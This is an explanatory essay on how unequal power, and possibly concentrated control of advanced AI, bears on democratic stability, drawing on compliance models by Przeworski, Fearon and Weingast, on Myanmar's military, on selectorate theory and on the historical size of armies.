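# Power asymmetry and democratic stability: how concentrated control of a powerful technology can change the rules of politics

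## What does balanced power mean in a democracy?

Power asymmetry means that some actors are much more able than others to get what they want despite resistance. Democratic stability means that competitive elections continue and the losers leave office. Political thinkers since Aristotle have suspected that a society cannot have much of both for long. People follow rules they dislike when they would lose too much by breaking them, but if money, weapons or organisation are distributed unequally enough, someone will have less to lose. On this view, a constitution survives because no party, army, class or company can ignore it without consequences.

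A new technology can upset such an arrangement. The telegraph, broadcasting and nuclear weapons each gave a few people control of something that many others needed or feared, and advanced AI may do the same on a larger scale. Judging these cases requires some terms, most of which are long established.

### Power in law and power in fact

The standard definition of power comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) defines it as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. It could rest on a title, a fortune, a militia or a well-kept secret.

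Weber thought this concept of power too broad to be of much use by itself, so he added a narrower one, authority: the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. He illustrated the difference with a big bank. A bank with a monopoly position can dictate terms to smaller banks and even force them into a cartel. This is power, but it becomes authority only when the bank's managers can give the other banks orders and expect obedience whatever the orders contain. Weber concedes that the line between the two blurs, as it does between debt and debt slavery. Companies that control an important technology are mostly in the same position as the bank. They can give orders only to their own employees, but other people still end up doing what they want.

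*Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) classifies power by its origin. De jure power is granted by political institutions, such as a vote or a seat in parliament. De facto power is what a group has regardless of those institutions, because of its wealth, its weapons or its ability to solve the "collective action problem" of getting members to act together when each would rather leave the effort to the rest. Small groups find this easier, so a few hundred landowners can often outmanoeuvre a few million labourers.

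A group can lose power in law and still keep it in practice. The American Civil War ended slavery in the US South, but the planters went on running large estates on cheap labour for generations. They obstructed workers who tried to move, took away their vote, and used intimidation and lynching. The law had changed, but the planters had largely kept their land and their capacity for organised violence. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite spends more on lobbying or paramilitaries under democracy than under dictatorship, because democracy gives citizens an advantage that the elite has to offset.

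Who belongs to the elite depends on the country. The elite are often the rich, but Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Our Argument*, also count white people in South Africa and, in some periods, the army in Argentina.

### Democracy and its stability

The minimal definition of democracy, which goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, suits a question about power. The political scientist Adam Przeworski defends it in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, where he defines democracy as a system in which competitive elections select the rulers. Other definitions add equality, justice, participation or dignity. Przeworski (2024) points out in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* that people disagree about which values belong on the list, and that the longer the list grows, the fewer countries qualify as democracies. On the minimal view, a government whose laws half the country finds repulsive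 is still democratic as long as voters remain free to vote it out.

Voters can remove a government only if they are free to speak and organise, neutral people count the ballots, and courts apply the election law to everyone. In *Polyarchy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl lists eight such guarantees and reduces them to two dimensions: how openly people may oppose the government, and how many people may take part. Britain at the end of the eighteenth century had vigorous opposition but a tiny electorate, while the Soviet Union had universal suffrage but almost no opposition. Dahl judged that the right to vote loses most of its meaning without the right to oppose. He used the word "polyarchy" only for countries that score high on both dimensions, because he thought no large country was fully democratic.

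Stability, then, means only that this arrangement survives. A stable democracy may be corrupt or very unequal, and frequent changes of government are not a sign of trouble. In the data Przeworski had in the 1990s, democracies lasted longest where the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two.

### Three ways a democracy can end

The most visible way to upset a democracy's balance of power is a coup, a sudden and illegal seizure of government by a small group. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Elsewhere, it notes, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take power, because the plotters persuaded the other troops not to intervene.

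Democratic backsliding is slower, and an elected government carries it out. The legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq, whom Przeworski quotes, describe it as gradual decay in competitive elections, in rights of speech and association, and in the rule of law. Individual steps can be hard to condemn. In 2014 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan made it easier for Turks living abroad to vote, which extended a democratic right but also added a bloc of reliable supporters. Silvio Berlusconi had tried much the same in Italy in 2006 and lost the election because of it. When backsliding is far advanced, the opposition can no longer win elections, or can win but not take office.

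This kind of ending worries researchers most now. V-Dem's *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies* (2026), which summarizes a Swedish institute's yearly ratings, puts nearly a quarter of the world's countries in this category in 2025, while 18 were becoming more democratic. The United States fell from 20th to 51st place out of 179, and its score dropped by 24 percent in one year. This score measures *liberal* democracy, which includes courts, checks on the president and civil liberties. V-Dem re-scores elections only in national election years, so the American figure for 2025 reflects damage to the guarantees around elections but doesn't show whether the elections themselves got worse. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) reports worldwide declines in the credibility of elections and the effectiveness of legislatures.

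A democracy can also end while it still holds elections, if those elections no longer decide anything. In the crude version, a one-party state holds votes as a ritual. In a subtler version, votes are counted honestly and governments change, but the winners cannot change what matters most to voters because somebody outside the government controls it. Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "captured democracy" for a similar case, in which the regime survives for a long time but its economic institutions favour the elite throughout.

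Strictly, a captured democracy passes the minimal test, which is a weakness of the test. Przeworski's 2024 wording, under which citizens decide by whom "and, to some extent, how" they will be governed, gives a slight basis for excluding such a democracy. But there is no agreed point at which "to some extent" becomes "not at all". Unlike a coup, the end of a democracy through capture may have no clear date, and the people living through it may reasonably disagree about whether it has happened.

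### Where the idea of balance comes from

In the *Politics*, Aristotle argued that balanced power depends on a city's class structure. He thought that the very rich do not know how to obey and the very poor do not know how to command, so a city made up only of these two classes is one of masters and slaves. He wanted a middle class large enough to outweigh either the rich or the poor, and ideally both together. Without one, he expected extreme democracy, oligarchy or tyranny.

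Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that the structure of government should balance power, because anyone who has power will extend it until he meets a limit. Power has to check power, so different people or bodies should make laws, carry them out and judge cases. His model was an idealised England in which the king held executive power, the nobles had one legislative chamber and the people's representatives had the other. Each part of that government had the backing of a social group with its own interests and resources.

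The Americans who wrote the constitution of 1787 had no nobility to build on. James Madison, defending their draft in the *Federalist* essays, offered two substitutes. In number 51, he proposed giving the officials of each branch both the means and the personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." In number 10, he argued that unequal property would always create factions, but that a large republic would have so many of them that a majority could rarely unite to oppress the rest. Madison's fear of the majority was therefore close to the opposite of the modern fear. As Dahl remarks in *Who Governs?*, his study of New Haven, the framers looked at a society of rough equals and wondered what would restrain an unscrupulous majority.

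People often confuse Madison's two substitutes, which are different kinds of balance. Balance among branches depends on who has the legal power to veto, appoint, impeach or overrule, while balance among groups depends on who has money, members, weapons and newspapers. Either can exist without the other. For example, if a single party holds the presidency and the legislature and has picked the judges, the branches are still legally separate, but the people in them have little reason to resist one another.

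Dahl believed that Americans were wrong to put their trust in constitutional rather than social checks on power. Madison's premise, as Dahl restates it in *A Preface to Democratic Theory*, is that any person or group will tyrannise others unless somebody else can impose penalties or offer rewards. Dahl replied that the penalties that matter come mainly from society. He wrote that without certain social prerequisites, "no constitutional arrangements can produce a non-tyrannical republic" (quoted in reading notes on adambrown.info).

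Some of Przeworski's figures fit this view. Parliamentary systems, where the executive depends on the legislature and the two branches largely merge, had an expected life of 72 years, compared with 21 for presidential systems, which separate the branches. These figures make it hard to believe that democracies survive because their powers are separated. They aren't evidence against separating powers, though, because Przeworski attributes the gap to sitting presidents' advantage in elections.

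Dahl based his picture of a balanced society on New Haven. Before 1840, a small group of old families had the wealth, education, social standing and public offices all at once, which he called cumulative inequality. Industrialists then took over the wealth, and later politicians from immigrant families became popular with voters, though they had few other resources. Inequality was still enormous by the 1950s. Fifty property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 taxpayers, held nearly a third of the city's assessed property. But the inequalities were "dispersed", meaning that those who led in one resource tended not to lead in the others. Dahl found no hidden group of businessmen running the city.

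Evidence from one city is weak support for a general theory. *Neo-Pluralism* (1983), a critique from the left, points out that the theory depends on the premise that no single asset, including money, confers excessive power. If one asset can be used to acquire the others, any dispersal of power is only temporary.

Dahl's *Polyarchy* offers a usable meaning for "balanced". It proposes that a government will tolerate its opponents when suppressing them would harm it more than tolerating them, and that competition is safest when government and opposition both feel secure. In this sense, power is balanced when every group that might want to shut the others out would lose more than it gained by trying, even if the groups are not equally powerful.

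### The puzzle of the armed state

That condition seems impossible to meet once the state counts as one of the parties. Weber elsewhere defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force, and opposition parties have no armies. Many countries have gone for generations without the government suppressing its opponents or the generals removing the government, even though each should be able to do so at any time. Przeworski calls it a miracle that "people who have guns obey those without them."

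Election losers had more reason to accept defeat when most men could fight about equally well. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that societies adopted majority rule for the sake of peace, by giving authority to the side that already had more force. Among equally armed men, an election is a forecast of who would win a civil war, so the losing side has little reason to fight. Przeworski accepts this reasoning but argues that once war becomes professional and technical, vote counts no longer indicate who would win. Votes still show a government who would resist if it cheated, and over what, but that is a much weaker deterrent than the prospect of losing.

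The usual answer to the puzzle comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, and concluded that all rulers, even the worst despots, have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like beasts, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion". A modern state's overwhelming force also consists largely of people, including soldiers, police, tax inspectors, judges and payroll clerks, who can refuse orders, stall, leak information or stay at home. Much of the balance of power therefore lies inside the state, between those who give orders and those who would have to carry them out.

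Weber reached a similar view by a different argument. He observed that ruling large numbers of people normally takes a staff, and that a staff that obeys only for pay is unreliable, so rulers also encourage the belief that their orders are legitimate. He also saw that this gives the population limited protection, because a chief and guards who share an interest against a helpless population can stop even pretending to everyone else that their rule is legitimate. Soldiers who can refuse orders may still obey them, and soldiers who stand aside may be doing what the plotters of a coup asked of them. Judging how far rulers' need for soldiers and workers has won people a share of power requires historical evidence.

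If the answer is even partly right, technology matters to constitutions, because it helps to determine how many people a government needs and which ones. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, fear that AI could replace much of the coalition that heads of state have had to keep on their side. There are three routes by which a technology might tip the balance:

- **Force.** Weapons and surveillance change who would win a fight, and how many people have to agree to start one.
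- **Money.** Hume noticed that a group with great property and even a small formal share of power can stretch that share until it matches the property. He thought the House of Commons had done so.
- **Control of something others depend on.** This is the position of Weber's bank, which needs neither soldiers nor votes as long as the other banks have nowhere else to go.

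## Why would anyone able to seize power accept the rules?

One explanation is that they expect to do better by accepting the rules. A party that loses an election can still win the next one. If it calls in the army instead, it might lose the fight and will probably wreck part of the economy it hoped to run. Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that this can be enough to sustain a democracy even if nobody in it values democracy for its own sake. Such a democracy is self-enforcing, meaning that every actor able to overturn the rules does better by keeping them. It has to be self-enforcing because no higher authority can make a government hold elections.

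Przeworski only sketched the model behind this argument. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2006) wrote it out in a few lines of algebra and explained why he thought it inadequate.

### When complying beats fighting

Two parties, R for the rich and P for the poor, compete for the government over an endless series of terms. Controlling it for one term is worth 1 and being in opposition is worth nothing. The model needs four more numbers, all between 0 and 1:

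- *p* is R's chance of winning any given election, so P's chance is 1 − p.
- *q* is R's chance of winning a fight, after which the winner keeps the government for good. P's chance is 1 − q.
- *a* is the share of all later income that a fight destroys.
- *δ* (delta) is the value a party puts on next term's income relative to this term's.

An income of 1 in every term, discounted in this way, adds up to 1/(1 − δ). Under democracy R can expect a fraction p of that, so democracy is worth p/(1 − δ) to R. A fight gives R a chance q of governing a damaged economy forever, which is worth (1 − a)q/(1 − δ). The factor 1/(1 − δ) appears on both sides and drops out, so R complies when

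p ≥ (1 − a)q

P does the same sum with its own odds. It complies when 1 − p ≥ (1 − a)(1 − q), which rearranges to

p ≤ (1 − a)q + a

Both parties follow the rules when p lies between these two limits. The distance between the limits is always a, so the more a fight would destroy, the larger the gap a democracy can tolerate between a party's electoral strength and its strength in a fight.

Suppose R expects to win two elections in five, so that p = 0.4.

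| Situation | a | q | Both comply if p is between | R, with p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, costly fight | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 and 0.65 | complies |
| One-sided odds, costly fight | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.63 and 0.93 | rebels |
| Even odds, cheap fight | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 and 0.55 | rebels |

A new technology can therefore lead a party to stop following the rules either by improving its odds of winning a fight or by making a seizure of power less destructive. The second danger is easier to overlook because nobody has gained a military advantage. If a seizure left the banks open and the power stations running, a party with a 50% chance of winning a fight but only a 40% chance of winning an election would have little reason to wait for the next vote.

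The condition also makes the idea of balance more exact. If R would win nine fights out of ten, democracy survives as long as R also wins most elections. Democracy is at risk when a group's political weight no longer matches its capacity for force.

Patience (δ) also matters in a slightly different version of the game, where a party that has just lost can seize the current term as well as all later ones, and the damage starts at once. Complying now means giving up the current term, so the party complies only if p ≥ (1 − a)q/δ. With even odds and a costly fight, a party with p = 0.4 complies if δ is 0.9 but rebels if δ is 0.8.

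### Buying off the stronger side

A party with one-sided odds can use the threat of rebellion to demand election rules that raise its p to 0.63, such as reserved seats, favourable districts, or a vote limited to property owners. Departing autocrats often write such rules themselves. *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois, 2026) cites Chile, where Augusto Pinochet stacked the senate with appointees, and Brazil, Peru and Ecuador, where property or literacy tests for voters lasted until the 1980s. By the count the paper uses, the outgoing regime had written the constitution in 39 of the 80 transitions to democracy since 1945.

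The alternative is to let election losers keep more. In a later version of the model, Przeworski gave the winner only a share x of the spoils and left the rest to the loser, so R's average income per term is px + (1 − p)(1 − x). If the two sides are equally likely to win a fight and fighting does little damage, R expects 0.45 per term from a fight and only 0.4 from winner-take-all elections. If losers keep 30 percent, elections give R 0.46 and it complies. On these assumptions, sharing doesn't secure compliance when R is nearly certain to win a fight. R then expects 0.63 from fighting, and even an equal split after every election would give it only 0.5.

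In *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, Mittal and Weingast generalize the idea of lower stakes into a requirement they call the limit condition. A constitution must protect what people with the power to disrupt democracy value most. When it doesn't, frightened groups may support a coup, as they did in Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973.

What powerful people most want to protect may be indefensible. For decades the United States admitted slave states and free states in roughly equal numbers, so that the South kept a veto in the Senate. The *American Civil War Project*, a summary on Barry Weingast's Stanford website, reports that after this "balance rule" failed, slaveholders saw Lincoln's party as a direct threat to their economy, and eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded rather than accept the election of 1860. The earlier bargain had kept the peace among those able to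 break it, while keeping other people enslaved.

Most such bargains don't last long. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, put the half-life of a democratic constitution adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years. Mittal and Weingast think a large part of the reason is that circumstances change. Economies boom and collapse, inventions alter how citizens deal with one another, and groups gain or lose strength, so rules that once gave everyone a reason to comply stop doing so. To survive, a constitution needs a way to renegotiate its rules before the losers change them by force.

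### How citizens can threaten a ruler

In the model q is a given number, but in practice a ruler's odds depend on how many people turn out against him, and each person has to guess what the others will do. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this guessing as the main difficulty in limiting a government's power.

His game has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. In each round the ruler can violate the rights of one group, both or neither, and each group then decides whether to challenge him. A group loses something by challenging him, and the challenge works only if both groups join in. The ruler's obvious strategy is to violate only B's rights.

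Suppose a violation takes 3 from its victim and a challenge to the ruler takes 1 from each participant. If the game lasts one round, A keeps 1 by not joining a challenge, and B gives in because it can't win alone. In a long game, if A abandons B now, B won't help when the ruler turns on A, and the ruler can rob them both in every round. A does better to give up 1 today to avoid losing 3 in each later round if its discount factor δ is above one quarter. If A is patient enough, it will even refuse a share of what the ruler took from B.

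Unfortunately, the opposite outcome is just as consistent. If A and B each expect the other to stay at home, both will, as expected, and the ruler takes what he likes. Two countries could have identical armies, laws and incomes, yet their rulers could behave very differently because the citizens expect different things of one another.

Fearon points out that the "consensus" that protects citizens in this game is only a pact of mutual aid. Citizens may disagree about taxes, religion and nearly everything else, but they have to agree on what counts as a violation, and groups with conflicting interests seldom do so on their own. A written constitution can help by defining violations in advance. Mittal and Weingast note that such definitions often come from pacts between rival elites during a crisis, and admit that too little is known about how this happens.

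Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the point to law in general. Ordinary people can punish a wrongdoer by refusing to cooperate with him, but only if enough of them classify the same acts as wrong. That requires a public standard that is clear, stable and open to all. They say they can't yet explain how to build such a standard in a country that lacks one.

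### What elections add

Fearon's main complaint about the earlier models is that they don't make clear why anybody needs elections if the threat of rebellion is enough to discipline a ruler. In Przeworski's model, a coin toss would share out power just as well as an election, and better if the parties weighted the coin to match their odds of winning a fight. Fearon objects similarly to Acemoglu and Robinson's models, in which the rich extend the vote to head off a revolution, because a dictator with a middling income would choose the same tax rate as the voters do.

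Przeworski answers part of this question. The parties could agree to divide the spoils permanently, but no contract can cover every decision a ruler will face. Whoever makes the decisions it doesn't cover can use them to weaken everybody else, and will then have less and less reason to honour the contract, so it is safer to let that power change hands. This is a good reason for rotation, but it doesn't explain why millions of people should have to vote for it to happen.

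Fearon's own explanation is that elections solve an information problem. In his model, a ruler divides a sum v among the citizens each term and keeps the remainder, and he falls if enough citizens protest. When everybody can see the whole division, they can threaten to rise if he short-changes anyone. Stealing everything gets him v once, while giving the citizens a total of X each term and staying in office is worth (v − X)/(1 − δ). He will therefore pay X as long as it is no more than δv. With δ at 0.9, the citizens can limit him to a tenth of the money without elections.

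Now suppose each citizen sees only what he receives. The ruler can cheat people one at a time, and none of them can tell whether others have the same grievance. A lone protester achieves nothing if the public never hears of him. Fearon proves that when a protest has to reach some minimum size before outsiders notice it, every peaceful outcome of this game leaves the citizens with nothing. A few well-organised groups might avoid this result because each could make its protest visible, but a large, scattered population can't.

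Elections help citizens coordinate against a ruler who breaks the rules. Everyone knows the election date, so everyone can see at once if the ruler cancels it, and the vote count adds up grievances that people could not otherwise compare. Citizens then only have to be ready to revolt if the vote doesn't take place or the loser refuses to leave. Elections also reduce the need for revolts. People often can't tell whether a government is stealing or just unlucky, so without elections they would have to revolt in every slump to keep rulers honest. With elections, they can vote the government out and keep revolt as a threat.

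This works only if people can see the violation. Fearon identifies subtle fraud as the weak point. A ruler might ban one candidate, buy one television station, pack the electoral commission and pad the vote in a few districts. No single step is a clear signal to rise, and citizens who get different information about the count again cannot coordinate. Election monitors may help. Fearon cites a study by Susan Hyde of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which observers were placed almost at random. In the first round, the incumbent received almost 6 percent less at polling stations with observers.

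In the model, a ruler who controls communications can stop people from learning how many others are angry, which improves his odds in a fight even if he acquires no weapons.

### The narrow corridor

Weingast and Fearon concentrate on how citizens can restrain a ruler. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a weak state is dangerous too. They compare the power of the state with the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise and make demands. Where the state is far stronger, the result is despotism, and China is their leading example. Where society is far stronger, there may hardly be a state at all. The Tiv of Nigeria kept anyone from becoming too powerful, partly through accusations of witchcraft, but they had no government to protect people from feuds or the pressure of custom. Liberty develops in the corridor between these conditions, where a capable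 state faces a society able to control it.

A country stays in the corridor only if the state and its citizens both keep growing stronger. The state takes on new tasks, citizens organise to supervise them, and the state then has to become more capable to meet their demands. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. If they are right, a tool that strengthens the government becomes a threat only when the government learns to use it much faster than citizens, courts and newspapers learn to respond.

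Nobody has a good independent measure of how strong a society is. If we treat a country's loss of freedom as proof that it left the corridor, the theory will fit every case and therefore be useless. The compliance condition has a milder form of this problem, because q is hard to observe before a conflict starts.

### Do balanced democracies last longer?

The survival figures that Przeworski reported in the 1990s give the balance thesis some support. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held more than two thirds of the seats in the legislature, as one would expect if opponents with no chance of winning have less reason to obey the rules. But a party that is already manipulating elections will tend to win majorities that large, so the majority may be a result of democratic decline rather than a cause of it.

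National income mattered far more. A democracy with an income per head below $1,000, in 1985 dollars adjusted for purchasing power, had an expected life of about eight years, compared with about eighteen years for one between $1,001 and $2,000. No democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1976. These findings predate the present wave of backsliding, and they don't prove that rich democracies can't fall.

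Income does not appear in the compliance condition, and doubling every payoff leaves both inequalities unchanged. Wealth might still matter if fighting destroys a larger share of a complex economy, which raises *a*, or if well-off people care less about the extra gain from winning. Both seem plausible, and the survival figures can't distinguish between them.

Fearon doubts that economic conditions are the main explanation for transitions to democracy. Between 1989 and 1992 the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half, and 18 of the 31 transitions took place outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. These countries can hardly all have crossed an income threshold in the same four years. He thinks it more likely that people who watched others bring down a dictatorship began to expect their own neighbours to turn out to protest. He concedes that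 his models don't explain this kind of spread, though it fits his emphasis on coordination.

In *When is Democracy an Equilibrium?*, Chacón, Robinson and Torvik (2011) offer a more direct challenge, arguing that an even balance of power between parties can cause civil war. A party's voters can also fight for it. A small party may have no hope of winning an election, but it has no hope of winning a war either, so it does not start one. When two parties are evenly matched, each has a reasonable chance of winning a war.

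That alone wouldn't make them fight. If a party's odds are the same in an election and in a fight, p equals q, and the condition for complying always holds. But the prizes differ, because Chacón and his co-authors assume that parties have to attract voters with promises but can coerce people into fighting for them. In their model, a party with a large lead can promise voters less than its rival and still expect to win. As the contest tightens, the leading party has to promise more and wins less often, so elections are worth less to it. When fighting breaks out in the model, this stronger party starts it.

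*A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) opens by comparing two former British colonies, Guyana and Mauritius. People of East Indian descent made up about half the population of Guyana and about 70 percent of Mauritius, and politics in both countries divided them from everyone else. On the usual view, the closer contest in Guyana should have favoured democracy. Instead, Forbes Burnham created a one-party state there, while Mauritius remained democratic under Seewoosagur Ramgoolam's Labour Party. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Ramgoolam's opponents evidently did have a chance of winning. The paper mentions that he was the only ruler in sub-Saharan Africa to lose office in an election in the 1980s.

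The evidence from Colombia is harder to dismiss. Liberals and Conservatives there formed militias and fought in La Violencia, which killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people from the mid-1940s to the early 1960s. Using data for 1946 to 1950, Chacón and colleagues found more intense fighting in municipalities where support for the two parties was more even. Municipalities can differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that balance caused the violence. But it suggests that a balance of power is a poor way to keep the peace when both sides have armed followers and fighting would do them little damage. In their model, as in the simpler one, democracy is safe at any distribution of support if conflict would be damaging enough.

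### Elections without a threat from citizens

Bidner and colleagues question whether ordinary citizens need to pose any threat. Regime insiders are the people most likely to remove a dictator. A dictator can share money with them but not the top job, so they always have a reason to plot. A competitive election gives them a chance of getting the job peacefully, which makes waiting more attractive.

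The voters in this model have no weapons and never rebel. They can only refuse to re-elect a leader who has ignored a defeat. A leader who can no longer win elections can no longer offer his rivals a peaceful way to take turns in power, so he has to worry about coups again. He may therefore prefer to step down when he loses. The model also suggests that falling state revenue might lead to elections, because a leader with less money to hand out has to offer insiders something else.

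Some of the history fits this argument. Only 9 of 47 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had competitive elections in 1985–89, but 38 had them in 1990–94. Even then, 37 of the 47 fell short of full democracy, mostly because they lacked limits on the executive and wide participation. Foreign donors and the end of the Cold War could also explain the increase in elections. The argument is still a useful correction, because the balance of power that makes elections possible may exist among a few dozen people who could each overthrow the others, while everybody else has very little power.

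Myanmar's generals held elections although nobody could then overthrow them. Fearon and Francois think the generals wanted an end to sanctions, more foreign investment and less dependence on China, and may also have feared that an uprising would one day remove them. But the generals needed a way to trust whoever won the elections.

If the army gave up power, a new government would have an incentive to give it just enough to make a coup not worth attempting. Taking power back is harder than keeping it, so the soldiers would get less than they had as dictators. Foreseeing this, they would never leave. The constitution that Myanmar's generals introduced in 2008 tried to solve this problem by reserving a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army, enough to veto any amendment, and barring the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi from the presidency. After her party won the 2015 election, it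 created the post of State Counsellor, ranked it above the president and gave it to her. The generals signaled that a coup was possible, but then accepted the change.

In Fearon and Francois's account, the generals were better protected by income that no new law could easily take away. The army kept the ministry that ran local administration. Military-connected businesses controlled the jade trade, which the campaign group Global Witness valued at $31 billion in 2014, or about half of official national income. The generals' families and friends also ran the conglomerates that foreign investors needed as partners. The elected government would have had to start a fight with the military to take any of this.

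The arrangement lasted about five years. In November 2020 Aung San Suu Kyi's party won by an even larger margin, including in military strongholds. On 1 February 2021 the army arrested her and took over, and civil war followed. The regime held elections in December 2025 and January 2026 in the areas it controlled, without the opposition parties.

Fearon and Francois suggest that the generals saw the landslide as a sign that their ability to stage a coup was declining. This is partly guesswork, since Myanmar's army is secretive, but it exposes a gap in the basic model, which treats q as fixed. A group that would comply at today's odds may try to seize power now if it expects much worse odds later. Any visible shift in power can create this incentive, even one that favours democracy.

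### Do people really calculate like this?

These models would have seemed cold to many political scientists in the decades after the Second World War, who explained stable democracy mainly by culture and thought that losers concede because they believe they should. Przeworski has little patience with that explanation, as the political science site Good Authority notes in an account of his 1991 argument. Yet he describes a consolidated democracy as one in which "no one can imagine acting outside the democratic institutions", and people who can't imagine a coup aren't calculating its expected value.

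While the balance of power is stable, the two explanations are nearly impossible to tell apart, because losers accept defeat whether they act on principle or calculation. The two kinds of loser should behave differently when power shifts. The philosopher John Rawls called a peace that rests only on interests a *modus vivendi*, and expected it to fail once one side became strong enough to do better by breaking it. If he was right, a sudden technological advantage would test how strongly people in a democracy believe in its rules.

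Norms also affect whether a coup is worth attempting. Officers who think coups are wrong lower a plotter's chance of success, and citizens who refuse to work for usurpers increase the damage a coup does. Fearon and Francois suggest that time under elected government can strengthen these attitudes, and point to the remarkable popular resistance in Myanmar after the 2021 coup. The generals there ignored the norm against coups, but they lost far more by seizing power because other people held to it.

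Good Authority uses the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 to show how such attachments can also break down. If Republican leaders try to overturn a fair result, Democrats may conclude that they would have little chance of winning again once Republicans returned to power. Democrats then become less willing to follow the rules, which gives Republicans more reason to distrust them. In the example with even odds and a costly fight, a party complies only if it expects to win at least 35 percent of elections. If it lowers its estimate from 40 percent to 30, it has a reason to rebel, even though its chance of winning a fight has not changed.

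## Did rulers share power because they needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers?

A ruler's odds of winning a fight, and the damage the fight would do, depend on the people who carry the weapons, keep the factories running and pay for it all. Many political scientists think ordinary people got political rights because rulers gave a share of power to those they couldn't do without. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) traces this idea to a pamphlet on the Athenian constitution from the fifth century BC. Its anonymous author disliked democracy but conceded that the poor men who rowed the city's warships had a claim to their influence.

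If rulers share power with people because they need them, people should gain rights when they become useful to rulers and risk losing those rights when they stop being useful. Soldiers, strikers and taxpayers have different kinds of leverage, and the evidence is much better for some of these groups than for others.

### How many supporters does a ruler need?

Even a dictator needs some people's support to stay in office. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) bases a theory of government on the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest group of those people whose support keeps the leader in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the size of W depends on the voting rules. In a one-party state,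 S might be the party's members and W a few dozen officials and generals.

Leaders can spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private goods such as bribes, monopolies and easy jobs, which go only to supporters. Suppose a leader has $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them $100 each, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, she can offer only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. Once she needs more than fifty supporters, each bribe would be less than $20, so the public good is a better way to stay in power.

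Most real policies mix the two kinds of goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates's study of farming in Africa. Government marketing boards bought farmers' entire crop, usually below the world price, and governments then offered cheap loans, seed and fertiliser. A government could choose who got the fertiliser, whereas a better crop price would have helped every farmer.

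The size of the selectorate affects loyalty. A challenger can promise anything to a supporter who deserts the leader, but after taking power he will choose a coalition to suit himself. The deserter's chance of a place in it is W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a ruler needs ten of twenty eligible officers, the chance is one in two. If he needs ten of a thousand, it is one in a hundred. His supporters then have good reason to stay with him, and he can pay them less. A ruler therefore does best with a small coalition drawn from a large pool of replaceable people.

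This reasoning assumes that the current ruler never drops his own supporters. Stalin, Mao and Saddam Hussein dropped many of theirs, often by killing them. In *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, Zeilberger (2024) concludes that if insiders feel no safer under the ruler than they would under his rival, the ruler has to match the rival's best offer and has nothing left for himself. Purges may therefore remove dangerous people, but the ruler has to offer the remaining supporters more to keep them.

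None of this explains why a winning coalition would ever grow from ten people to ten million. Leaders do better with a small one, so something has to force them to expand it. The oldest proposed explanation is military need.

### Soldiers

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed a measure called the military participation ratio, the share of a population that a state uses for war. He expected rulers to make concessions and society to become more equal when armies needed a large share of the population, and a steep hierarchy when a few expensive specialists, such as armoured knights, could win wars.

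Onorato and colleagues measured nearly the same ratio for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, using 443 cases, each covering one great power in one year of war.

| Century | Average army in wartime | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew throughout the period, but until the twentieth century they grew no faster than populations. One explanation for the later, faster growth is the railway. An army on foot had to live off the land it crossed, and Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Trains could carry enough food for millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them. France first made serious military use of railways in 1859. After that year, wartime armies were on average two million men larger, and the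 share of the population under arms was two percentage points higher. Armies made no comparable jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army.

After 1970 the share fell back to roughly its level before 1859. Cruise missiles and other precise weapons let a few specialists do from a distance what had once taken many soldiers. By the late 1970s Soviet planners feared that such weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army west across Europe.

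The evidence is better for the rise than for the fall. In the simplest analysis, each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, and accounting for track removed most of the jump in 1859. But the results depend a good deal on the two world wars, and great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

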